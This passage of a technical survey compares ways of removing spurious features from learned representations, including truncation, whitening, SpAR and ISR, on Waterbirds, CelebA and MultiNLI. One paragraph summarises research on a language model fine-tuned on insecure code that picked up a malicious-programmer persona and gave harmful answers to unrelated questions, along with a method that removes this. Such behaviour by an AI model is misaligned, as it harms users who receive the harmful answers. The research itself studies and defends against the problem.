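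Proposition 3 rules out mixed features by giving each feature its own entry, so limiting rank also limits the number of features. A real network can mix features in its earlier layers, and the decoder's reconstructions suggest this happened in the digit experiment. Limiting rank can therefore leave an invariant feature, a spurious feature or a mixture of the two.

The outcome also depends on how well each feature predicts the training labels. Training on several domains, as in DomainBed, weakens the link between a label and any one background or style. When Park and colleagues applied the rank term, the colour or corruption matched the label in 95% of the training examples, as often as the background matches the bird in Waterbirds. Colours and corruptions are also probably easier to learn than shapes.

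The penalties also differ in form. The nuclear norm can shrink a representation without making its entries more correlated, whereas Park and colleagues' term directly rewards correlation. The nuclear norm seems to have been less effective at creating bias when they tried it in their method, since minority accuracy in the first task was 53.9%, hardly better than upweighting without a biased encoder. Explicitly decorrelating the features in SimCLR did not remove the bias, so raising rank is not a dependable remedy.

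The rapid decline of the trailing singular values suggests a risk in truncation. If biased training leaves a digit's shape in directions with small singular values, truncation will tend to remove shape before colour. The fine-tuned Waterbirds networks in the rank experiments above were less vulnerable because four components kept nearly all the information needed for the minority groups.

### Limiting the rank of a correction

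A low-rank correction can change a classifier without discarding any features. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, keep a trained network's class scores $f(x)$ and add a correction that depends on only $k$ directions of the representation $h$:

$$f_{new}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top h .$$

Only the matrix $A$ is learned. The directions in $V_k$ come from a covariance matrix that weights each example in proportion to $e^{c(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to the correct label and $c$ sets how strongly errors count. With $c = 3.5$, an example with $p = 0.1$ counts about 20 times as much as one with $p = 0.95$. If these were typical values for minority and majority examples, the weighting would roughly balance a 5% minority against the rest. The weighting can therefore reduce how much the leading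 directions mix bird and background, without using group labels.

With no group labels for training or tuning, the method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. This is evidence for a low-rank correction along error-weighted directions, but it isn't evidence for discarding the remaining features, because the original scores still use the trailing directions that $V_k$ omits.

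Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, apply a similar idea to every weight matrix in a language model. They subtract the weights before fine-tuning from those after it, take the SVD of the difference, and keep only the $k$ largest components:

$$\Delta W = W_{ft} - W_{base} = USV^\top, \qquad \widetilde W = W_{base} + U_kS_kV_k^\top .$$

The edited model needs no further training. For an input $h$ to the layer, the output is

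$$\widetilde W h = W_{base}h + \sum_{i\le k}s_i\,u_i\,(v_i^\top h),$$

so the original layer still receives all of $h$. The singular values rank directions by how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response, not by how much the features vary. At $k = 0$, the result is the original model, whereas a probe truncated to zero directions would have no features at all.

Sun and Troitskii tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used CivilComments and three tasks in which the spurious feature is the overlap in wording between two texts: MNLI, FEVER (checking claims against evidence) and QQP (recognising paraphrased questions). The group gap is accuracy on majority examples minus accuracy on minority examples, measured on group-balanced validation data.

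The table gives the largest reduction in the gap for which accuracy fell by less than two points. The share of components kept is in brackets.

| Task | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 68% (20%) | 42% (20%) | 60% (5%) |
| MNLI | 41% (5%) | 23% (10%) | 45% (5%) |
| FEVER | 42% (20%) | 34% (15%) | 44% (10%) |
| QQP | 45% (5%) | 45% (5%) | 38% (5%) |

The gap shrank in all twelve cases, by 23% to 68%. The abstract describes a reduction of up to fivefold on CivilComments, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold. Truncation needs no group labels, but choosing the share of components this way does. Reporting the result for the best share on the same data used to choose it also favours the method.

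### Separating tail removal from reversion

Sun and Troitskii propose that fine-tuning stores broad task patterns in the leading components of the weight change and spurious patterns in the trailing ones. In their controls on CivilComments, the order of the components mattered. When they kept the smallest components instead of the largest, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap did, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. On average, a random selection equals the whole weight change multiplied by the share of components kept, so it is also a rough control for weakening the fine-tuning overall.

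Sun and Troitskii also compared truncation with LoRA, which limits the rank of the weight change throughout training. At ranks from 16 to 256, LoRA never matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning while also reducing the gap. Some low-rank versions had smaller gaps, but only because they had learned the task less well. They suggest that training with a fixed rank puts the task and the spurious pattern into the same few directions, which resembles the mixing in Park and colleagues' representations.

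The spectrum of the weight change shows no sign of a boundary between the task and the spurious pattern. In the layers examined, it took 73–78% of the components to account for 90% of the spectral energy, and the spectra looked alike for every dataset. With such a spectrum, keeping 20% of the components discards at least about 30% of the energy, so the "tail" contains a substantial part of the weight change.

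Removing so much of the change may just restore the original model's behaviour. Suppose the original model gives every example a score of 1 in favour of the right class, and fine-tuning adds 2 for majority examples and subtracts 2 for minority ones, which leaves the minority score at −1. Shrinking the entire change to 40% of its size gives scores of 1.8 and 0.2, so the model classifies both groups correctly even though the change contains only a spurious pattern.

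Sun and Troitskii built a case like this from IMDB film reviews. They put a fixed marker at the start of every negative training review and no positive one. In the test data, half the reviews in each class had the marker. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 88% to 51% and produced a group gap of 83 points. Keeping only 5% of the components restored accuracy to 87% and cut the gap to about 4 points.

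On this task, keeping 20% of the components reduced the gap by only about 24% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 68% on CivilComments. Most of the marker's effect was therefore in the leading components. On CivilComments, accuracy stayed near its fine-tuned level while the gap shrank, which fits the proposed separation better. However, Sun and Troitskii caution that each reduction on the four main datasets may come from removing the spurious pattern, partly reverting to the original model, or both. Settling this would require measuring what the leading and trailing components respond to.

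Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, prove that a spurious pattern can be the top component of the weight change. They study LoRA fine-tuning in which every example shares an unintended trait, such as the persona of a malicious programmer. If the trait pushes the weights in the same direction each time, these pushes add up. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the average size of the push, $\mu_T$ the average gradient from the task itself and $r_T$ the number of directions over which the task is spread. With enough training examples, the top singular vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ match the trait's directions $u_S$ and $v_S$ closely:

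$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S| \gtrsim 1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}} .$$

If the task gradient is half as large as the trait's push and is spread over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The theorem assumes that the push is much larger than the task gradient. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that the pretrained model assigns the trait low probability.

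The method repeats the fine-tuning while blocking updates along the top component. In a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure code, this kept 98% of the task performance and removed all the harmful answers to unrelated questions that ordinary fine-tuning had caused. Truncating the tail would have kept the blocked component.

The IMDB marker resembles such a trait, since it appears in every negative review and nowhere else. Mentions of identity in CivilComments predict the label less consistently, which may be why truncating the tail worked better there. As with features, the position of a spurious pattern in the spectrum depends on the data and the training, so always removing the tail will sometimes keep the pattern and discard information the task needs.

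## Whitening and targeted removal as alternatives

Truncation treats low-variance directions as unreliable. Whitening, which Holstege and colleagues tested as a step before fitting a probe, rests on nearly the opposite assumption. It keeps every direction but rescales them all to the same variance, so that high-variance directions no longer have more influence on the probe. Other methods delete directions, as truncation does, but choose them using labels, unlabelled test inputs or several training environments.

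### Why an ordinary probe favours leading directions

Let $q_j$ be the $j$-th principal direction of the centred features and $\lambda_j$ the variance along it. Whitening divides each example's position along $q_j$ by the standard deviation there. A matching change to the weights leaves the score the same:

$$z_j = \frac{q_j^\top x}{\sqrt{\lambda_j}}, \qquad v_j = \sqrt{\lambda_j}\;q_j^\top w, \qquad w^\top x = \sum_j (q_j^\top w)(q_j^\top x) = \sum_j v_j z_j .$$

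Every $z_j$ has variance 1, so the size of $v_j$ measures how much direction $j$ typically moves the score. Because the directions are perpendicular and have unit length, the squared length of $w$ is

$$\lVert w\rVert_2^2 = \sum_j (q_j^\top w)^2 = \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j} .$$

This is the penalty formula that helped explain why one default penalty can suit one network and not another. Under this formula, a low-variance direction also incurs a larger L2 penalty than a high-variance direction with the same influence on the score. If two directions have variances of 25 and 1, the penalty for the second is 25 times as large.

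The probe still prefers the spurious feature as the penalty shrinks to zero, because on separable data it approaches the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin $y_i w^\top x_i$ of at least 1. Gradient descent with no penalty approaches the same classifier. In the simulations by Holstege and colleagues, the spurious entry is five times as large as the invariant one, so a weight of 0.2 on the background gives a score of about ±1 and adds only 0.04 to the weight vector's squared length. Getting the same score from the bird adds 1, so a probe that relies on the background can add more weight to memorise the minority examples and still have the shorter vector.

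After whitening, the penalty is $\sum_j v_j^2$, which equals $w^\top\Sigma w$, the variance of the scores. This discourages margins larger than necessary. Suppose bird and background are both free of noise and agree in 90% of examples. A probe that uses only the bird can give every example a margin of exactly 1. If the background has a third of the bird's influence, the margins are 4/3 in the majority and 2/3 in the minority. Raising the minority margin to 1 requires multiplying all the weights by 1.5, which raises the majority margin to 2. The average squared margin is then 3.7 instead of 1, so the whitened objective favours using only the bird.

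### What whitening does not correct

The worked two-feature example shows the limits of this argument when the features are noisy. With squared loss and a penalty of strength $\tau$ on the whitened weights, the best probe has

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}b}{1+\tau},$$

where $b$ is the covariance of the features with the label. The penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor and so changes no predicted class. The table compares worst-group accuracy for three sizes $g$ of the spurious feature, given unlimited training data.

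| Probe | $g = 0.3$ | $g = 1$ | $g = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank, no penalty | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Full rank, very strong L2 penalty | 96.8% | 62.3% | 4.4% |
| Truncated to one direction | 97.0% | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Whitened, any L2 penalty | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Truncation and whitening therefore have opposite effects. An L2 penalty helps to suppress the spurious feature when that feature is small, and whitening removes this protection. When the spurious feature is large, the penalty suppresses the bird feature instead, and whitening prevents this. In both cases, whitening does no better than the unpenalised probe, which still uses the background because the background predicts the label in training.

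A theorem by Holstege and colleagues gives the same result for separable data. It applies to their simulated model, with more noise features than examples, and to the classifier that logistic regression approaches as the penalty shrinks to zero. As the sample grows, the whitened classifier's weights on the invariant and spurious features approach the least-squares weights $\Sigma^{-1}b$. These weights give the background about 2% of the bird's influence in the paper's low-noise simulation, and 33% with the worked example's noise. Whitening removes the advantage that a spurious feature gains from its size, but the feature keeps some influence because it predicts the label.

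### Results on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

For the main experiments, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They fitted L2-regularised probes on the original, standardised and whitened representations. For each version, they tried 24 penalty strengths and chose the one with the highest validation accuracy, weighting every class equally. They used no group labels, and their validation data had the same spurious correlation as the training data. The Waterbirds validation set, for example, included only 13 waterbirds on land.

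On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 over standardising, averaged over ten runs. Standardising therefore lowered it by about ten points compared with no preprocessing. Whitening also gave a statistically significant gain on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Average accuracy across groups followed the same pattern, so the gains on images did not reduce accuracy for the other groups as a whole.

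The Waterbirds gain is much larger than the three-point gain from keeping four components of a fine-tuned ResNet-50, which was within the spread between runs. The two gains come from different studies with different baselines, and neither compared the methods directly.

To test whether whitening worked for the expected reason, Holstege and colleagues calculated each probe's Rayleigh quotient after converting its weights back to the original coordinates:

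$$\frac{w^\top\Sigma w}{w^\top w} .$$

A probe's Rayleigh quotient is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the square of the probe's weight along each direction. It is highest when the probe uses only the leading direction. Ordinary probes had high quotients on all three datasets, and whitened probes had much lower ones. Standardising lowered the quotient less than whitening did.

The quotient measures reliance on large directions, whether or not they are spurious. In the two-feature example, a probe truncated to one direction has the highest possible quotient whether its worst-group accuracy is 97.0% or 3.3%. On MultiNLI, a real dataset, the quotient fell but worst-group accuracy hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a large feature, and that a classifier may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They list the method's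 assumption that large features are spurious as a limitation.

More recent networks gave similar results, except that standardising worked about as well as whitening on CelebA with a vision transformer. Whitening also improved deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. Whitening seems to help less when a probe already avoids the large directions.

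### Noise in small directions

Whitening can be unstable because it divides by standard deviations that may be close to zero. The risk is greatest when there are about as many features as examples. Suppose there are 1,000 of each, and every feature is independent noise with variance 0.4. The sample variances along the principal directions range from almost zero to about 1.6. By a standard result on random matrices, about a fifth of them are below 0.04, a tenth of the true value. Whitening stretches these directions more than three times as much as it should, and the probe can then use them to fit individual examples.

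The theorem by Holstege and colleagues lets us estimate the damage. Let $\psi$ be the number of noise features divided by the number of examples. For $\psi$ above 1, the noise features add a variance of about $0.0097/(\psi-1)$ to the scores of new examples in their simulation. The estimated minority accuracy is 99.8% at $\psi = 1.1$ but only 83% at $\psi = 1.01$. Their simulations also showed poor accuracy when there were as many noise features as examples. Accuracy recovered with fewer noise features because the probe could no longer fit the labels through noise. It also recovered with more noise features because the probe could spread the fit over many small weights.

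The proposed remedy is an estimator by Ledoit and Wolf that keeps the sample directions but corrects each eigenvalue for sampling error. On the three real datasets, its results did not differ significantly from those of plain whitening. On Waterbirds, a probe on a representation with nearly 4,800 entries would be close to the dangerous ratio of entries to training examples, but a ResNet-50 probe is not.

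Truncating first is another way to make whitening more stable. In the example with 1,000 noise features, discarding the directions with sample variance below 0.04 would limit the excess stretching to about threefold, but would also discard any bird information they contain. This keeps about 800 of the 1,000 directions, a much higher rank than in the truncation experiments above. Truncating to a few directions before whitening is riskier. At $g = 3$ in the two-feature example, rank 1 discards most of the information about the bird, and whitening the one remaining direction only changes its scale.

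Holstege and colleagues did not test truncation before whitening. A useful experiment would be to whiten only the leading components of a network fine-tuned on Waterbirds, since four of them held nearly all the information needed for the minority groups. Ghanooni and colleagues' spectral penalty makes the eigenvalues more equal during pretraining, which might also reduce the need for whitening to divide by very small numbers.

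### Choosing features with the training labels

Supervised principal components, a method that Bair and colleagues (2006) developed for gene data, uses the labels before computing the components. *Survival prediction from clinico-genomic models* explains that ordinary components ignore the response, so nothing guarantees that they are associated with patient survival. *Statistical strategies for constructing health risk models with multiple pollutants* describes a version for studies of air pollution:

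1. Fit a separate model for each feature and rank the features by how strongly they are associated with the response.
2. Keep the features above a threshold, which cross-validation chooses by prediction error.
3. Compute the principal components of the remaining features and use the first few for prediction.

The first step addresses Jolliffe's criticism of selecting by variance alone, but it does not distinguish invariant features from spurious ones. *Semi-Supervised Methods to Predict Patient Survival from Gene Expression Data* points out that if two types of tumour have different genetic profiles, almost any weighted sum of the gene measurements will be distributed differently in the two types. The same reasoning applies to images with different backgrounds, so a component can just as easily predict the background as the bird.

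In the two-feature example, the invariant entry (the bird) correlates more strongly with the label than the spurious entry (the background), so a strict threshold keeps only the bird. If $g = 3$ and the method can use only one component, in-domain accuracy is 88.9% with both entries and 97.7% with the bird alone, so cross-validation would discard the background. This would raise worst-group accuracy from 3.3% to 97.7%. But if the method can use two components, keeping both entries gives the best in-domain accuracy, 98.5%, and worst-group accuracy falls to 89.9%. If the bird entry were noisier, a strict threshold could discard it first.

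### Using unlabelled test inputs

A model can also adapt to the test distribution if unlabelled test inputs are available. *Out of the Ordinary* (Eyre, Creager and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method for regression, SpAR (Spectral Adapted Regressor). It assumes covariate shift and, like the work of Tang and colleagues, focuses on directions that vary little in the training data but widely in the test data.

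SpAR first fits an ordinary least-squares model. It then finds the singular directions $e_j$ of the test features and compares the expected errors from removing and keeping each one:

$$\text{remove: } t_j\,(e_j^\top w^\star)^2, \qquad \text{keep: } t_j\,\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{(q_i^\top e_j)^2}{s_i^2} .$$

$t_j$ is the squared singular value of the test features along $e_j$, $w^\star$ is the true weight vector, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The $q_i$ and $s_i$ are the singular directions and values of the training features. This kind of projection achieves its lowest expected error when it removes every direction for which the first error is smaller.

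The true weights are unknown, so SpAR uses the fitted weights, which are noisy. To account for the noise, it multiplies the error from keeping a direction by a constant before the comparison. In the experiments, the constant is about 10.8, which removes 99.9% of directions whose true weight is zero.

SpAR's rule for removing directions amounts to a significance test. It keeps a direction only if its fitted weight is more than about 3.3 standard errors from zero. Eyre and colleagues describe SpAR as removing directions whose variance differs most between training and test, but the test variance cancels, as it does in the earlier rule for discarding a direction. The test inputs determine only which directions SpAR examines.

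Eyre and colleagues compared SpAR with PCR truncated to one component in a simulation with two inputs. In the case with a distribution shift, the inputs had variances of 5 and 0.00001 in the training data and 1 and 40 in the test data. In the case without one, the variances were 1 and 40 in both sets. The table gives total squared error on the test data.

| What the response depends on | Least squares | PCR, one component | SpAR |
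|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only the second input | 2,540,000 | 159,000 | 159,000 |
| Almost only the first input | 2,540,000 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Both inputs | 2,540,000 | 127,000 | 127,000 |
| Both inputs, no shift | 1.7 | 804 | 1.7 |

In the first and third rows, both methods discard much of the signal, but this is better than using a weight that the training data cannot determine. In the last row, PCR discards a useful input only because it has less variance, while SpAR keeps it.

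SpAR offers little protection against a strong spurious correlation. If the two-feature example has 4,795 training examples, as Waterbirds does, the weight on the spurious entry is about 32 standard errors from zero, so SpAR would keep it. The closest experiment used pictures of clothing whose colour was correlated with their angle of rotation, and the correlation was reversed in the test data. SpAR reduced the error of an ordinarily trained network only from 0.155 to 0.154. On PovertyMap, a task of predicting household wealth from satellite images, it raised the worst-group correlation between predictions and true values from 0.497 to 0.512, though the standard deviation across data splits was about 0.1.

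### Comparing training environments

Training data from several environments can show which features change. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, assume that the representation is a linear mixture of invariant and spurious features, $x = Az_{inv} + Bz_{spu}$. Within a class, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, while the mean of the spurious features may vary. Let $m_e$ be the mean representation of one class in environment $e$, and $\mu_e$ the corresponding mean of the spurious features. The invariant part cancels when we compare two environments:

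$$m_e - m_{e'} = B(\mu_e - \mu_{e'}) .$$

The first version of the method, ISR-Mean, applies PCA to these class means, removes the leading directions and fits a probe on what remains. Ordinary truncation would keep the leading directions, but ISR-Mean removes them because variation between environments within a class is a sign that a direction is spurious. With unlimited data, the method recovers the best invariant classifier if there are more environments than spurious directions and the spurious means vary in enough different ways.

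In the two-feature example, we can treat the two backgrounds as environments. The mean waterbird representation is $(1, g)$ on water and $(1, -g)$ on land, so the means differ only in the spurious entry. Removing that entry gives 97.7% accuracy in every group, whatever the value of $g$.

A second version, ISR-Cov, compares the covariance of a class in two environments and removes the directions along which it changes. Two environments can be enough even with many spurious directions, but the variance of the spurious features must differ between them. In the two-feature example, the background feature has the same variance on land and water within each class, so ISR-Cov could not identify it.

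Wang and colleagues tested the methods on trained networks by treating each value of the spurious attribute as an environment and replacing the last layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ordinarily trained networks, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Original last layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

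ISR-Cov lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.1% to 90.1%, but raised it on Waterbirds. The methods also worked when only some of the Waterbirds training images had background labels. ISR-Mean reached 73.4% worst-group accuracy with 10% of the images labelled, and ISR-Cov reached 80.9% with half labelled.

These gains are much larger than those truncation by variance has achieved on Waterbirds or CelebA, and they include gains on a text dataset. However, the method requires labels for the spurious attribute, which could instead be used to create balanced data for deep feature reweighting. The method can also remove useful information if the invariant features differ between environments. For example, if most of the landbirds photographed on water belonged to one species, the difference in class means would include that species' appearance.

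### Entangled features

Labels for the spurious attribute may not be enough to isolate it. Darbinyan and colleagues had more information than such labels provide about Waterbirds, because they used a segmentation model to mark the bird's pixels in each training image. They estimated how strongly each entry of a pretrained representation responded to the bird and to the background, then fitted probes on only the entries that responded most to the bird.

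With a ResNet-50, keeping the best 100 entries raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. This was about a third of the possible improvement, since a probe fitted on all the entries but with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%. When the representation was randomly rotated before entries were chosen, a probe on 300 of them reached only 55.8%. The original entries were therefore partly aligned with bird and background, but not enough to separate the two by deleting entries. With DINOv2, keeping the entries that responded most to the bird made the results worse, probably because most entries responded to both bird and background.

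A linear transformation separated the features better than selecting entries did. Darbinyan and colleagues used group labels to train the autoencoder described in the rank experiments. One part of its code predicted the bird, another predicted the background, and a third held whatever else was needed to reconstruct the representation. They weighted every group equally and penalised dependence between the first two parts. With the ResNet-50, a probe on the bird part did better than one on selected entries, and truncating the bird part to 20 components brought the probe's performance close to the result with balanced data. Truncating the original representation had made the probe worse, so PCA helped only after the autoencoder had used group labels to make the bird features dominant.

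### Removing the wrong direction

A simple way to find a spurious direction is to subtract the mean representation of one attribute value from that of the other. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained on CelebA with a penalty on the share of total feature variance that lies along the direction between the means for men and women. They also tested a penalty on the distance between men and women with the same hair label. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-18, from a single run of each method.

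| Base method | No penalty | Variance along gender direction | Distance within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.3% | 39.5% | 61.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 50.9% | 40.0% | 82.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.7% | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 79.6% | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| DebiAN | 66.5% | 46.7% | 77.2% |

Penalising variance along the gender direction lowered worst-group accuracy for four of the five methods. Deng and colleagues attribute this to lost information about hair colour. Blond hair is more common among the women in the dataset, so the difference between the overall means for men and women includes a difference in hair colour.

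The two-feature example shows how much harm this can do. The difference between the overall means for the two backgrounds points along $(0.8, g)$, because the kind of bird also differs between them. Removing that direction completely leaves a score proportional to

$$(y + 0.5e) - 0.8\,(a + 0.5e') .$$

The usual background now lowers the probe's score for the correct label. Accuracy is 99.8% in the minority groups but only 62.3% in the majority groups, for every value of $g$. Comparing backgrounds within one class, as ISR-Mean does, avoids this mistake and gives 97.7% accuracy in every group.

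The within-class penalty reduced the gender information in the network but did not eliminate it. In ordinarily trained networks, a linear classifier predicted gender with 93.2% accuracy without the penalty and 80.0% with it. Accuracy at predicting lipstick, which is strongly correlated with gender in CelebA, fell from 89.2% to 76.6%, while accuracy at predicting narrow eyes stayed at 85.3%. Losing information about lipstick may not matter for classifying hair, but it could harm a later task that uses the same representation.

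Deng and colleagues also fitted new probes on the original biased data. A network trained with group DRO had 86.3% worst-group accuracy with its own last layer, but only 40.7% with a new probe, about the same as an ordinarily trained network. Adding the within-class penalty raised the new probe's accuracy to 64.1%. A network's robustness may therefore not carry over to a new probe fitted on biased data.

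### Requirements and failures

The table compares the methods by the information they need beyond ordinary labelled training data.

| Method | Additional information | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | None to apply it, but group labels help in choosing the rank | It discards an invariant feature with little variance |
| Whitening | None | It amplifies noise in small directions, or removes a penalty that was suppressing a small spurious feature |
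| Supervised principal components | None | It keeps a spurious feature that predicts the training labels well |
| SpAR | Unlabelled test inputs | It keeps a spurious feature whose weight the training data determines precisely |
| ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov | Environment labels for at least some training examples | They remove invariant features that differ between environments, or miss spurious ones that do not |
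| Selecting entries with bird masks | A mask for each training image | Single entries respond to both bird and background |
| Group-aware autoencoder | Group labels | The bird part still contains some background information |
| Within-class distance penalty | Spurious-attribute labels and retraining of the network | It weakens correlated features that another task may need |
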